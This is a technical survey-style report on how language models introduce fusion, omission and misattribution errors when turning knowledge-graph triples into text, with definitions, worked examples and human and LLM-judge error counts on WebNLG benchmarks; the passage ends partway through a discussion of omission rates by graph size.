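# How language models distort knowledge-graph facts when they write them up as text: fusion, omission and misattribution

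## How facts in a knowledge graph become sentences

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The subject is an entity, such as a person, place, company or book, and the object is either another entity or a plain value such as a date. Search engines and voice assistants use knowledge graphs, and developers now connect them to large language models, so that a system can look up a few triples and have the model write an answer from them. Even when every triple is correct, the model may join two facts by a link that the graph does not contain, leave a fact out, or attach a fact to the wrong person.

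Three triples from DBpedia, a knowledge graph that takes its facts from Wikipedia, describe the American astronaut John Blaha:

- (John E Blaha, occupation, fighter pilot)
- (John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio)
- (John E Blaha, birthDate, 1942-08-26)

*The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) expresses all three triples in one sentence. The sentence names Blaha once, gives the place and date of birth between commas, and ends with "worked as a fighter pilot". Turning triples into text is called verbalisation. The three triples form a small graph because they share a subject. Another triple that has San Antonio as its subject and gives the city's country would extend the graph by one step.

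The other graph that recurs in this field is Wikidata, which volunteers edit. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), a study of vandalism on Wikidata, describes it as the shared repository of structured data for all Wikimedia projects, including more than 300 language versions of Wikipedia, and says that search engines, Alexa and Siri also use it.

### From a question to an answer

A language model can answer many questions from its parametric memory, which is what it retains from training. That memory has gaps and goes out of date, and retraining is expensive. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this problem. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes RAG as any system that uses the user's question to fetch relevant information from an outside source, then puts both in the model's prompt. RAG that uses a knowledge graph as its source is usually called GraphRAG.

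Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the process into three stages: indexing the graph, retrieving a part of it, and generating the answer. They also write it as a probability. Let $q$ be the question, $\mathcal{G}$ the whole graph, $a$ an answer, and $G^*$ the best subgraph (the small part of the graph most relevant to the question). Then

$$p(a \mid q, \mathcal{G}) \approx p_\phi(a \mid q, G^*)\; p_\theta(G^* \mid q, \mathcal{G}).$$

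The exact expression would sum over every possible subgraph, but there are too many, so the system keeps only one. The first factor describes the generator, which has to write something correct from the triples it is given, and the second describes the retriever, which has to find the right triples. Fusion, omission and misattribution, as this report uses the terms, are faults in the first factor, and they can happen even when retrieval has worked perfectly. Another survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (2025), adds a query processor and an organizer to the retriever and generator, but it still separates finding facts from wording them.

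The steps are easy to see in KAPING, a simple system that Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023) describe in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*. Given the question "Who is the author of Lady Susan?", KAPING picks out the entity, *Lady Susan*, finds the matching entry in the graph, and collects every triple attached to that entry. For 27% of the questions in one of the paper's test sets, the entities had more than 1,000 triples, most of them useless for answering the question. KAPING therefore converts the question and each triple into numerical vectors and keeps only the few triples closest in meaning to the question. It writes each of these as a plain string, such as "(Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen)", and lists the strings under a line that introduces them as facts meaningful for the answer. The question follows, and the model replies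 "Jane Austen".

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will use the triples, or use them properly. Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024) list this among the weaknesses of supplying knowledge by prompt in *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations*. They note that the designer has little control over how the model uses the supplied text, and that the text may conflict with knowledge already stored in the model.

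KAPING's bracketed strings are only one way to put a graph into a prompt. Peng and colleagues also describe systems that fill the two entities into a sentence template for each type of relation, and others that write the graph as code or as a sequence of nodes. Some systems have a language model rewrite the retrieved triples as a paragraph, which is then used to answer the question. *Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) recommends this conversion when a model struggles with graph-shaped input. It also means that the facts are freely reworded before the question is answered. Peng and colleagues say such rewriting has the merit of enriching the semantic content of the triples, but enrichment is hard to distinguish from adding things the graph does not contain.

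### Systems that summarise the graph in advance

The designs above start with an existing graph and put its triples into the prompt largely unchanged. Other designs build the graph from a collection of documents. *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models* (2026) describes a growing body of such work and cites Microsoft's GraphRAG, by Edge and colleagues, as an example of designs that organise a collection into layers, from broad themes down to details.

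Microsoft's system uses a language model before any user asks a question. It splits the documents into chunks and has the model extract entities and relationships from each chunk, with a short description of each. It merges repeated mentions into the nodes and edges of a graph and summarises their descriptions. An algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities, and the model writes a report on each community. If the full material on a larger community would not fit, its report draws on the reports on the smaller communities within it. When a user asks a question, the model writes a partial answer from each batch of reports, rates how helpful each partial answer is, and combines the best into a final one. A single fact can therefore go through five or more rounds of writing by the model before a user reads it.

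A model can distort a fact while extracting it from text into the graph, as the paper's own example shows. In the source passage, about an invented chipmaker, Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip in 2016, and NeoChip's shares have just had their first week of trading. The model extracts the relationship that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded." The passage gives no end date for the ownership, which may have continued, since a parent company can keep a majority stake in a subsidiary that it lists. Edge and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that extracted relationships may not be explicit in the text. A model can make the same sort of error when it turns the graph's triples into sentences.

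Advance summaries also omit facts when a community has too much material for the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). The system adds descriptions starting with the best-connected entities and stops at the limit. At the lowest level of the hierarchy, a fact about a poorly connected entity may never reach the model that writes the report.

### The choices in a sentence

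An answer as short as "Jane Austen" leaves little room for error in the wording, but a description of someone's career leaves more. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) divides the work of turning data into text into six tasks. A writer, human or machine, has to decide which facts to include, what order to put them in, which ones to combine in a sentence, which words to use for each, and how to refer to the entities, and then put all this into grammatical sentences.

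Even two facts can be written up in many ways. *Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) uses the example of two triples, one giving John's birthplace as London and the other his employer as IBM. A writer can start from John, London or IBM, mention either fact first, and use one sentence or two. The paper counts 12 possible structures before any choice of wording. Writers can also reverse the direction of a relation. In the WebNLG data, people expressed the relation "manager" the other way round ("is managed by") in 68% of cases.

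Combining facts in one sentence, or aggregation, often makes a text readable. The 2017 survey has a football example in which Sadio Mane scores for Southampton at 12:22, 13:46 and 15:18. Three separate sentences would be tedious, so a good report says that he scored three times in less than three minutes. No record contains that time span, but it follows from the three records. The shape of the graph also influences sentence structure. Gardent and colleagues note that triples with a common subject tend to be joined with "and" (she was born in one place and worked as something), while triples that form a chain, where the object of one is the subject of the next, tend to produce relative clauses (an astronaut took part in a mission that some agency operated). A relative clause or a participle connects two facts more closely than separate sentences do, so the writer has to be sure that the data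 supports the connection.

Choosing the words can also introduce errors. A relation's name is often only a label, with no tense and little context. "Nationality: USA" can safely become "is American", but "occupation" doesn't show whether the person still has the job. Pronouns avoid repetition, but in a text about two men, "he" may refer to the wrong one.

Older systems made these decisions one at a time. In *Neural data-to-text generation*, Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019) rebuilt this pipeline with neural networks and illustrated it with three triples about the football coach Massimo Drago. Two use the relation "club", for Potenza and Catania, and the third names him as manager of Cesena. The first module orders the triples, putting the two clubs before the manager. The second divides them between two sentences. The third chooses the wording but leaves numbered slots for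 the entities, the fourth fills each slot with a name or a pronoun, and the last inflects the verbs. In the resulting text, Drago "played for" Potenza, "his own club was" Catania, and he is "currently" managing Cesena. This is a human-written reference text, the kind that systems learn from, and it already goes beyond its triples. The writer interpreted "club" in two different ways and added "currently", which is not in the data.

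One can inspect each step of such a pipeline, so if the ordering module drops a triple, the loss is visible before any sentence exists. But an early mistake spoils everything after it. Castro Ferreira and colleagues compared their pipeline with end-to-end networks, which map triples to text with no explicit stages, and found that the pipeline produced better texts and coped better with unfamiliar subjects. Moryossef and colleagues similarly complained that the end-to-end systems of the time were fluent but omitted, repeated, invented or changed facts. They suspected that planning and wording together were too much for one network. Both papers dealt with networks that learned the task from the WebNLG collection of about 25,000 texts, so the comparison does not carry over directly to today's models.

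Today's language models nevertheless work end to end. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a few tokens can settle several choices at once. A model that has written "Massimo Drago, who" hasn't stated any facts yet, but it has already picked the opening entity and begun a relative clause, so the sentence will have to join at least two facts. The instructions may be very short. In *Multilingual Verbalisation of Knowledge Graphs*, Song, Soto Martinez and colleagues (2025) ask for a text in the target language and add: "Include all the information from the triples regardless of their type or relevance."

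Prompting can bring back some of the old stages. In *Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation*, Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues (2025) had the small model Llama 3.1 8B either verbalise a whole graph at once or write a sentence for each fact and then combine the sentences. They scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written text and can still be high when a name is wrong. Working fact by fact scored slightly lower on familiar WebNLG graphs (15.6 against 16.9) but much higher on a set of new Wikidata graphs (18.2 against 8.8), which the researchers attributed to the new graphs needing little complex aggregation.

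WebNLG, the source of the Blaha and Drago examples, is the standard benchmark for this task. It pairs 9,674 sets of one to seven DBpedia triples with 25,298 human-written texts. It removes the first choice above because the text must express every triple in the set, so a missing fact counts as a mistake. An answer to a user's question, by contrast, may be right to leave out most of the retrieved facts. WebNLG's test sets are on the public web, and Song and colleagues think large models have probably seen them in training.

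### Faithful to the graph, true of the world

Text generated from a knowledge graph can be correct in two senses. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on keeping generated text consistent with its source, distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the model's input, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

A sentence can match the graph and still be false. In July 2018, a teenager asked Siri how old the comics writer Stan Lee was, and Siri replied that Lee had died on July 2, though he was still alive. According to Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018), a user had added a false date of death to Lee's Wikidata entry, and Siri had pulled it in automatically. Siri's answer matched the record, so better wording would not have corrected the error.

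A model may also add facts that its input does not contain. If it receives only the triple about *Lady Susan* and writes that the author was the English novelist Jane Austen, the sentence is true, but "English" and "novelist" came from the model's parametric memory. Such additions are not always true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), which examined machine summaries of documents, found that over 90% of the additions that could not be inferred from the source were wrong. Those models were much weaker than current ones and their input was prose, so the figure is weak evidence about how models handle graphs today, but it explains why researchers are reluctant to accept even true additions.

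Fusion, omission and misattribution are failures of faithfulness. Checking for them means comparing the text with the triples, regardless of whether the triples are true.

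## What counts as fusion, omission and misattribution

Comparing a text with its triples means comparing two sets of facts. Let $G$ be the set of input triples and $C(G)$ everything that follows from them, the triples themselves included. Let $y$ be the text and $F(y)$ the facts it states. $F(y)$ has to include links between facts as well as links between entities, since a sentence can present one event as the cause of another or place it later in time. The errors are then:

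- An omission is a triple in $G$ that $y$ was meant to convey and does not.
- An unsupported addition is a fact in $F(y)$ that lies outside $C(G)$, in other words a member of $F(y) \setminus C(G)$.
- A fusion error is an unsupported addition whose entities all occur in $G$ but whose link does not.
- A misattribution is an unsupported addition that differs from an input triple $(s, r, o)$ only in a swapped or reversed entity. It has the form $(s', r, o)$, $(s, r, o')$ or $(o, r, s)$.

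The closest precedent is *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020), which counts a text as correct if it mentions all the input facts and no others. Dušek and Kasner automate the test with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one passage follows from another. A template turns each triple into a plain sentence. If the generated text does not entail one of these sentences, a fact is missing, and if the sentences together do not entail the text, it contains something extra. In their example, the input describes Blue Spice as a pub by the river, and the text invites readers to bring their kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area. The text omits that Blue Spice is a pub and adds that kids are welcome, so it fails both checks. The check for extra content judges the text as a whole, so it can't distinguish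 a false link between known entities from an invented detail.

### A worked example

Consider four invented triples:

- (Ana Ruiz, employer, Norvik Lab)
- (Ana Ruiz, award, Hale Prize)
- (Tomas Berg, employer, Norvik Lab)
- (Norvik Lab, founded, 1998)

A model writes the facts up as "Ana Ruiz, who won the Hale Prize for her work at Norvik Lab, founded in 1998, collaborated with Tomas Berg."

| What the sentence states | Result |
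|---|---|
| Ruiz won the Hale Prize | matches a triple |
| Ruiz worked at Norvik Lab | matches a triple |
| Norvik Lab dates from 1998 | matches a triple |
| Ruiz won the prize for her work at the lab | fusion error |
| Ruiz collaborated with Berg | fusion error |

The only omission is Berg's job at the lab. A reader may guess that he works there, but people also collaborate across institutions. There are two false links. Ruiz could have won the prize for something she did elsewhere, and two employees of the same lab may never have met. Both links would be additions even if they were true.

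The sentence contains exactly the same names and date as the input, so a checker that only matched names would find nothing added or missing.

*XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) computes precision and recall from such a tally. It labels each fact correct, incorrect, omitted or extra. Precision is the number of correct facts divided by the number of facts the text expresses (correct, incorrect and extra). Recall is the number of correct facts divided by the number of facts in the input (correct, incorrect and omitted). The Ruiz sentence has three correct facts, two extra and one omitted, so its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4.

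Labels attached to triples can miss unsupported links between facts. In the paper's example, a text about Marie Curie says that after moving to Paris she researched radioactivity and discovered radium with her husband Pierre. The example labels the move and the marriage as extra content, but it has no label for two other claims that the input doesn't support: that the research came after the move, and that Pierre took part in the discovery.

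Suppose the model had written "Tomas Berg, winner of the Hale Prize, works at Norvik Lab." This is a misattribution, because the model gave Ruiz's prize to Berg. The text also omits Ruiz's prize. It is a fusion error too, because Berg and the prize both occur in $G$ and no triple links them. The definitions of misattribution and fusion overlap whenever the wrong entity comes from the input. If the model gave the prize to someone who isn't in the input, that would be misattribution without fusion. The "collaborated with" error is fusion without misattribution, since no input triple has that relation. If each error can be counted in only one class, misattribution is the more useful label for the overlap because it identifies the triple the model got wrong.

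A swap is harmless if the result is still in $C(G)$. For example, replacing Ruiz with Berg in the first triple produces the third. Reversing a symmetric relation is also harmless, so Efimov-Zhang and colleagues exempt relations such as "sibling" and "shares border with".

It isn't always clear which part of a misattributed fact is wrong. Thomson and Reiter (2020) give a basketball example in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. Lou Williams scored 14 points and had 1 rebound, and Solomon Hill scored 30 and had 6. The sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" contains either two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, which here is the wrong name.

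### Wrong subject and wrong source

In this field, "attribution" can also mean support by a source, as in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). There, a sentence $s$ is attributable to a source $P$, which can be part of a knowledge graph, if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to $P$, $s$". If a system writes that Ana Ruiz won the Hale Prize but cites the triple about Berg's employer, it has the right winner and the wrong source. If it writes that Berg won the prize, it has the wrong subject whatever it cites, and only this second error counts as misattribution here.

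When people share a name, a text can combine facts about different people as if they were one person, even though a source supports each fact. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley that Llama-2 wrote from retrieved Wikipedia passages. The biography said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man known for American football. Each statement has a Wikipedia page to support it, so checking the facts one by one finds no error, although neither man had both dates. Chiang and Lee propose grouping the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, then requiring a single person's page to support the whole group. In the definitions above, $F(y)$ therefore has to be about entities rather than names, and working out which entity a name refers to may require the whole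 text.

### Hard cases

People don't agree well on what counts as an addition. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues reused human judgements of restaurant descriptions in which agreement on the label "added" was 0.104, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One difficulty is deciding what follows from the input. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a text that says *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is simple, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions.

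A strict $C(G)$ contains only what follows from the graph by logic, arithmetic and the plain meaning of the relations, so "Norvik Lab employs Ana Ruiz" is in it. It excludes outside knowledge, even common knowledge, and anything merely probable. Thomson and Reiter discuss the statement that a Memphis Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis, which is almost certainly true, though the league sometimes stages games elsewhere. They count the statement as an error only if the game was played somewhere else, because they think this is what users care about. If the standard is faithfulness, the statement is an addition wherever the game was played.

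Deciding what the text states also takes some interpretation. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until the reader knows who "he" is and what time is meant, and "died over 15 years ago" depends on when it is read. Rashkin and colleagues therefore test the claim with these details filled in, rather than the words alone.

"Ana Ruiz won the Hale Prize because she worked at Norvik Lab" is clearly an error if the input doesn't give a cause for the win. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists unsupported causal relationships among the errors in machine-written summaries. Linking the two facts with "after which" is just as clearly an error when the input has no dates for them. But some temporal links do follow from the triples. If Norvik Lab was founded in 1998, Ruiz can't have started work there before then.

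Sentence order is harder to classify. Many readers of "Ana Ruiz joined Norvik Lab. She won the Hale Prize." will assume that she took the job first. One test is whether the writer could take the suggestion back without contradiction. By this test, the order only suggests the sequence of events, because the writer could add "though not in that order". A writer who had linked the two facts with "because" couldn't add "though not for that reason".

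The test is too lenient to apply everywhere. In an example from Thomson and Reiter, a report says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and then that "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas played for the other team. The writer could have continued "for the Suns" without contradiction, but almost any reader would assume that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. It seems best to include in $F(y)$ whatever an ordinary reader would take the text to mean, and to record separately any suggestions that rest on order alone.

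Given the triple (Norvik Lab, director, Ana Ruiz), a text that calls Ruiz "the director of Norvik Lab" implies that the lab has only one. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, so the absence of a second director from the input is weak evidence that there isn't one. "A director" avoids this implication but may suggest that there are several. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of both choices. For the triple (Austria, language, Austrian German), human writers wrote "the language", while OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote "a language spoken in Austria". The model's version makes a weaker claim, but it loses points on metrics that reward overlap with the human texts.

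John Blaha was born in San Antonio and is American, but inferring his nationality from his birthplace requires knowing which country San Antonio is in and assuming that people born in that country are citizens. If the input doesn't mention the United States, "American" is an unsupported addition that brings in a new entity. If the input also contains (San Antonio, country, United States), the same word is a fusion error, because it links Blaha to a country that is already in the input.

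Systems can also reinterpret values. Dušek and Kasner found some that turned a price range of "less than £20" into "cheap", and "family-friendly = no" into "adult-only". Their inference model rejected both. On a strict reading this was correct, because a pub can be unsuitable for families without barring children.

Dropping a date can introduce a false claim as well as an omission. Some graphs, such as Wikidata, attach qualifiers to a fact, such as the years someone held a job. If the input records that Ruiz worked at Norvik Lab from 2003 to 2009, "Ruiz worked at Norvik Lab" omits the qualifier. "Ruiz works at Norvik Lab" also falsely claims that she still works there. Text can also omit part of a fact while keeping both its entities. In a case study in *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026), a verbalised triple associated a film with a box-office region without mentioning a release or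 a date.

An answer may rightly leave facts out, so only facts in the part of $G$ that the question calls for can count as omitted. A question about where Tomas Berg works calls for a single triple. Dušek and Kasner recommend checking only for additions when a system chooses its own content, unless there is an explicit record of what it chose. Such a system can still omit too much. If the question is who works at Norvik Lab, replying "Ana Ruiz" leaves out Berg and suggests that Ruiz is the only person who works there.

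### What a triple leaves open

A triple has no tense, articles or connectives. English sentences often need articles, and readable paragraphs usually have some connectives, so a triple does not fully determine the sentence written from it. The model has to get the missing material from the other triples, the graph's conventions, or what it learned in training about how such sentences usually go.

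Models occasionally add comments about how to read or word a triple. When Priyanka and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a triple about an asteroid and told it only to generate text from the graph, it called the data "a bit ambiguous" and offered several readings. Given a footballer whose "club" was the Uruguay national team, it wrote that he "is a club for" the team, then added that "plays for" would also be correct.

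The researchers switched to a longer prompt that forbids commentary, describes relations as undirected and tells the model to "express them in the most natural way". The new prompt eliminated the recurring faults, but the model had to infer each relation's direction from what was plausible. That works for a book and its author, because only a person can be the author, but it would not help with (Ana Ruiz, supervisor, Tomas Berg), where either person could plausibly supervise the other.

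In ordinary prose, adding tense and articles to a triple is largely unavoidable. Since triples have no tense, a sentence that has one conveys more than its triple. Dušek and Kasner's fallback template, which works for any triple, would produce "The employer of Ana Ruiz is Norvik Lab." This is about as neutral as an English sentence gets, but it still adds "the" and "is".

A writer can avoid adding information by reporting the record itself ("The database lists Norvik Lab as an employer of Ana Ruiz"), though a page of such sentences would be tedious to read. Conventions can also justify a wording. If the graph's documentation defines a job without an end date as current, then "works" follows from the input. The definite article in "the birthplace" adds nothing, since a person has only one place of birth.

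Connectives are different, because English doesn't require a writer to explain how Ruiz's prize relates to her job. "Ana Ruiz works at Norvik Lab and won the Hale Prize" puts both facts in one sentence and leaves the relation open. Fusion errors are therefore avoidable, though they are most tempting when the facts have little to do with each other and the text has to read smoothly. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses a prompt that addresses this risk. The model is told to merge the parts of an answer into coherent prose, warned that some parts may seem unrelated, and forbidden to add "information or reasoning to merge them".

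Some evidence suggests that models can mostly avoid adding unsupported links between facts. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) split biographies into separate claims and had a model merge the claims back into prose. Perfect splitting and merging would have produced text that was 100% factual, but the results were 94.4% and 92.7% for material from two models. The researchers examined 20 faulty texts by hand, attributed the error to merging in 5 of them, and concluded that merging seldom introduces falsehoods. But they measured factuality, so they would not have caught an unsupported link that happened to be true.

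### Earlier classifications

Summarisation researchers had named most of these errors before today's language models existed. "Sentence fusion" was originally a neutral term for combining the content of two or more sentences into one. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) had people judge sentences that five systems had fused from news articles, and 38.3% of the sentences introduced incorrect facts.

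Faithfulness varied greatly with the method of merging. When a system set a piece of one sentence beside a piece of similar length from another, 82.55% of the results were faithful. When it replaced the description of an entity in one sentence with a description from the other, 53.06% were faithful, and with more complex rewriting the share fell to 25.20%. The last figure is rough, because the annotators often disagreed and the software that picked out the source sentences for them worked badly on complex rewrites. Still, the pattern fits the argument about connectives, that setting facts side by side is safer than working them into a new structure.

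*Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, shows how fusion can lead to misattribution. In one example, an article reports in one sentence that Robert Downey Jr. walked out of an interview and in another that the journalist had started asking personal questions. A system merged the two and had Downey asking the questions. The paper attributes such mistakes to systems failing to recognise what ties two sentences together, usually a person or thing that both mention. It found no such tie in 6.5% of the sentence pairs it studied. Often the only connection in these pairs was that one event followed the other, a link that undated triples can't support.

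The best-known classification is from Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. Of its seven types of error, the discourse link error comes closest to fusion. It covers mistakes in how a summary connects statements, particularly in time or by cause. In their example, the source says scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola and later run clinical trials, but the summary reverses the steps. The entity error covers much of misattribution, including swapping the two parties to an event. The classification has no category for omission, since a summary is supposed to leave things out.

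Pagnoni and colleagues' link errors are a narrower class than fusion errors. They look only for false links across statements, so they report none in one of their two datasets, where each summary is a single sentence. The Ruiz sentence contains two false links, but both are within one sentence. An annotator using their scheme would probably record "collaborated with" as a wrong relation or as content from outside the source.

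Annotators also found the types hard to tell apart. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 on the type of error. Later work gave link errors little attention. *FRSUM* (2022) moved them into "other" because they seldom appeared in generated summaries. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) found that three automatic metrics generally did worst on discourse errors.

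Thomson and Reiter designed their scheme for text generated from data, and used it on basketball reports written by neural systems of the time. Annotators mark wrong numbers, wrong names, wrong words, context errors, statements they can't check, and any other mistakes. The Isaiah Thomas sentence is a context error, a phrase that leads readers to a false conclusion because of the text around it. Only 19 of the 418 errors in 21 reports were context errors, and all three annotators agreed on just 7 of those. The scheme doesn't count omissions, because annotators mark only mistakes in the text itself.

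Language models make a different mix of errors from older summarization models. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, compared GPT-4 and the smaller Alpaca with BART, an older model trained for the task. In one conversation, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 calls Johnny "their son", though nobody in the conversation says so. The researchers called this kind of plausible but unstated link a circumstantial inference. It made up about 38% of the language models' errors and only 1% of BART's. The models also differed in their errors about who did or said what. In BART's summaries, 95% of these errors were pronouns or nouns with the wrong reference, while 58% of the language models' attributed information to the wrong source, usually the wrong speaker.

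Ferracane and colleagues partly defend circumstantial inferences. People leave out what their listeners already know, as Greg does when he doesn't tell Betsy that Johnny is his son, so a summary that fills in the family relationship may help readers. This defence is weaker for a knowledge graph, which may lack a triple linking Ruiz and Berg because no such link exists or because nobody has entered it.

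For graphs, Priyanka and colleagues sort failures of faithfulness into three types. Entity corruption is a misspelt or altered name or value. Contradiction is a wrong or reversed relation, such as saying that a novel wrote its author. Unsupported elaboration is plausible content that the graph doesn't state, including relations reworded with extra meaning. The false links in the Ruiz sentence would count as unsupported elaboration, but so would any harmless detail the model had added from memory. Readers therefore can't tell from the total for that type how many of the errors were fusions.

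## Error counts on benchmark graphs

The most direct way to measure how often these errors happen is to give models standard sets of triples and check what they write. Priyanka and colleagues did this in 2026 with six models. They fine-tuned two of them, training them further on graphs paired with human-written texts. One was T5-large, which has about 0.75 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and has long been the baseline for this task. The other was T5-Gemma2, a newer and larger model, for which they trained only a small set of added weights. They only prompted the remaining four: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 4, IBM's Granite 4.2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters.

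The prompt was the longer one described above, plus three worked examples from the training data, chosen because their graphs resembled the new one. In preliminary tests, scores rose as the number of examples increased from zero to three, then fell as more were added. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning, or set it to the minimum for GPT-5 mini, so the results are for models writing directly from the triples.

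The test graphs came from the 2017 and 2020 editions of WebNLG and from DART, a larger collection that adds restaurant descriptions and facts from Wikipedia tables to the 2017 WebNLG data. Priyanka and colleagues chose these benchmarks because their texts match their graphs more closely than in many other training corpora. The three datasets overlap, so similar results across them are not independent confirmations.

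### Counts by human readers

One researcher read the texts that T5-large and Nemotron wrote for the same 110 graphs from the 2017 WebNLG test set, and marked faithfulness failures and missing triples. A second researcher decided the doubtful cases. The table gives the number of texts, out of 110, with each kind of error.

| Error | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Any faithfulness failure | 14 | 9 |
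| Wrong or reversed relation, or altered name or value | 10 | 0 |
| Unsupported elaboration | 3 | 9 |
| Missing triple | 11 | 1 |

(The published breakdown accounts for only 13 of T5-large's 14 failures. Missing triples are a separate count.)

The difference between 14 and 9 could easily be due to chance. Priyanka and colleagues compared the models graph by graph and got a p-value of 0.36, so a gap at least this large would occur in more than a third of such samples even if the two models were equally prone to fail. They give no p-value for omissions, but the same test on the counts of 11 and 1 gives a p-value below 0.01, whether or not Nemotron's one omission was on a graph where T5-large also omitted something.

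T5-large dropped facts and garbled names and relations, while Nemotron kept nearly all the facts but made errors by adding to them. A reader who knows the subject may spot a misspelt name or a reversed relation, but a plausible addition looks like the rest of the text. The rates are rough, since nine failures in 110 texts are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%.

The comparison can't show that fine-tuning causes omissions or that prompting causes elaboration, because Nemotron also has more than 700 times as many parameters as T5-large and is years newer. Size can't be the whole explanation either, since T5-Gemma2 is much larger than T5-large and did no better in the automatic counts described below.

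A second human count, on a different sample, matches the first on omissions but not on the total. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had six specialists check texts for 100 WebNLG test graphs. The texts came from a fine-tuned BART, a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and a rule-based program that language models had written.

| Texts with | Fine-tuned BART | Prompted Llama 3.3 | Rule-based program |
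|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Omissions | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Minor slips, such as a misspelt name | 22% | 7% | 0% |

The specialists agreed well (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Their figure of 5% for Llama 3.3 is close to Nemotron's 8% (9 failures in 110). The two studies differ mainly in the fine-tuned model, since BART added unsupported facts three times as often as T5-large failed in any way. Prompted models can therefore look far more faithful than fine-tuned ones, or only about as faithful, depending a good deal on which fine-tuned model they are compared with. Both studies found few omissions by prompted models.

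### Larger graphs

Reading every text by hand is slow, so Priyanka and colleagues used two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, to check the texts for all 1,862 graphs in the 2017 test set. Each judge answered three yes-or-no questions about a text: whether the graph supports every fact in it, whether all names and values are right, and whether all relations are right. It then checked, one triple at a time, whether the text described each.

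DeepSeek flagged a faithfulness failure in 17.5% of the texts from the fine-tuned T5-large and 23.2% of those from the fine-tuned T5-Gemma2, compared with 4.5% for Gemma 4 and 8.5% to 9.7% for the other prompted models. GLM flagged fewer failures, with 12.1% and 16.4% for the fine-tuned models and 2.4% to 5.3% for the prompted ones. DeepSeek also answered "no" to all three questions for 146 of T5-large's texts and 198 of T5-Gemma2's, but for no more than 46 from any prompted model.

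Errors became more common as graphs grew. The next table uses DeepSeek's verdicts. The figures for the prompted models combine the results for each graph size in the paper's appendix, weighted by the number of graphs.

| Model | Faithfulness failure, 1–2 triples | Faithfulness failure, 4–7 triples | Missing triple, 1–2 triples | Missing triple, 4–7 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 8% | 26% | 3% | 27% |
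| T5-Gemma2 | 9% | 38% | 3% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 | 3% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Granite 4.2 | 6% | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4% | 12% | 1% | 4% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 5% | 12% | 1% | 6% |

The fine-tuned models got worse much faster in percentage points, but the difference is smaller in proportional terms. The share of Nemotron's texts with missing triples rose about ninefold, from 0.6% to 5.7%, which is close to T5-large's proportional increase.

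Some of this growth is simple arithmetic, because a larger graph offers more chances to drop something. If a model omits each triple with probability $q$, independently of the others, the share of $n$-triple graphs with at least one omission is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

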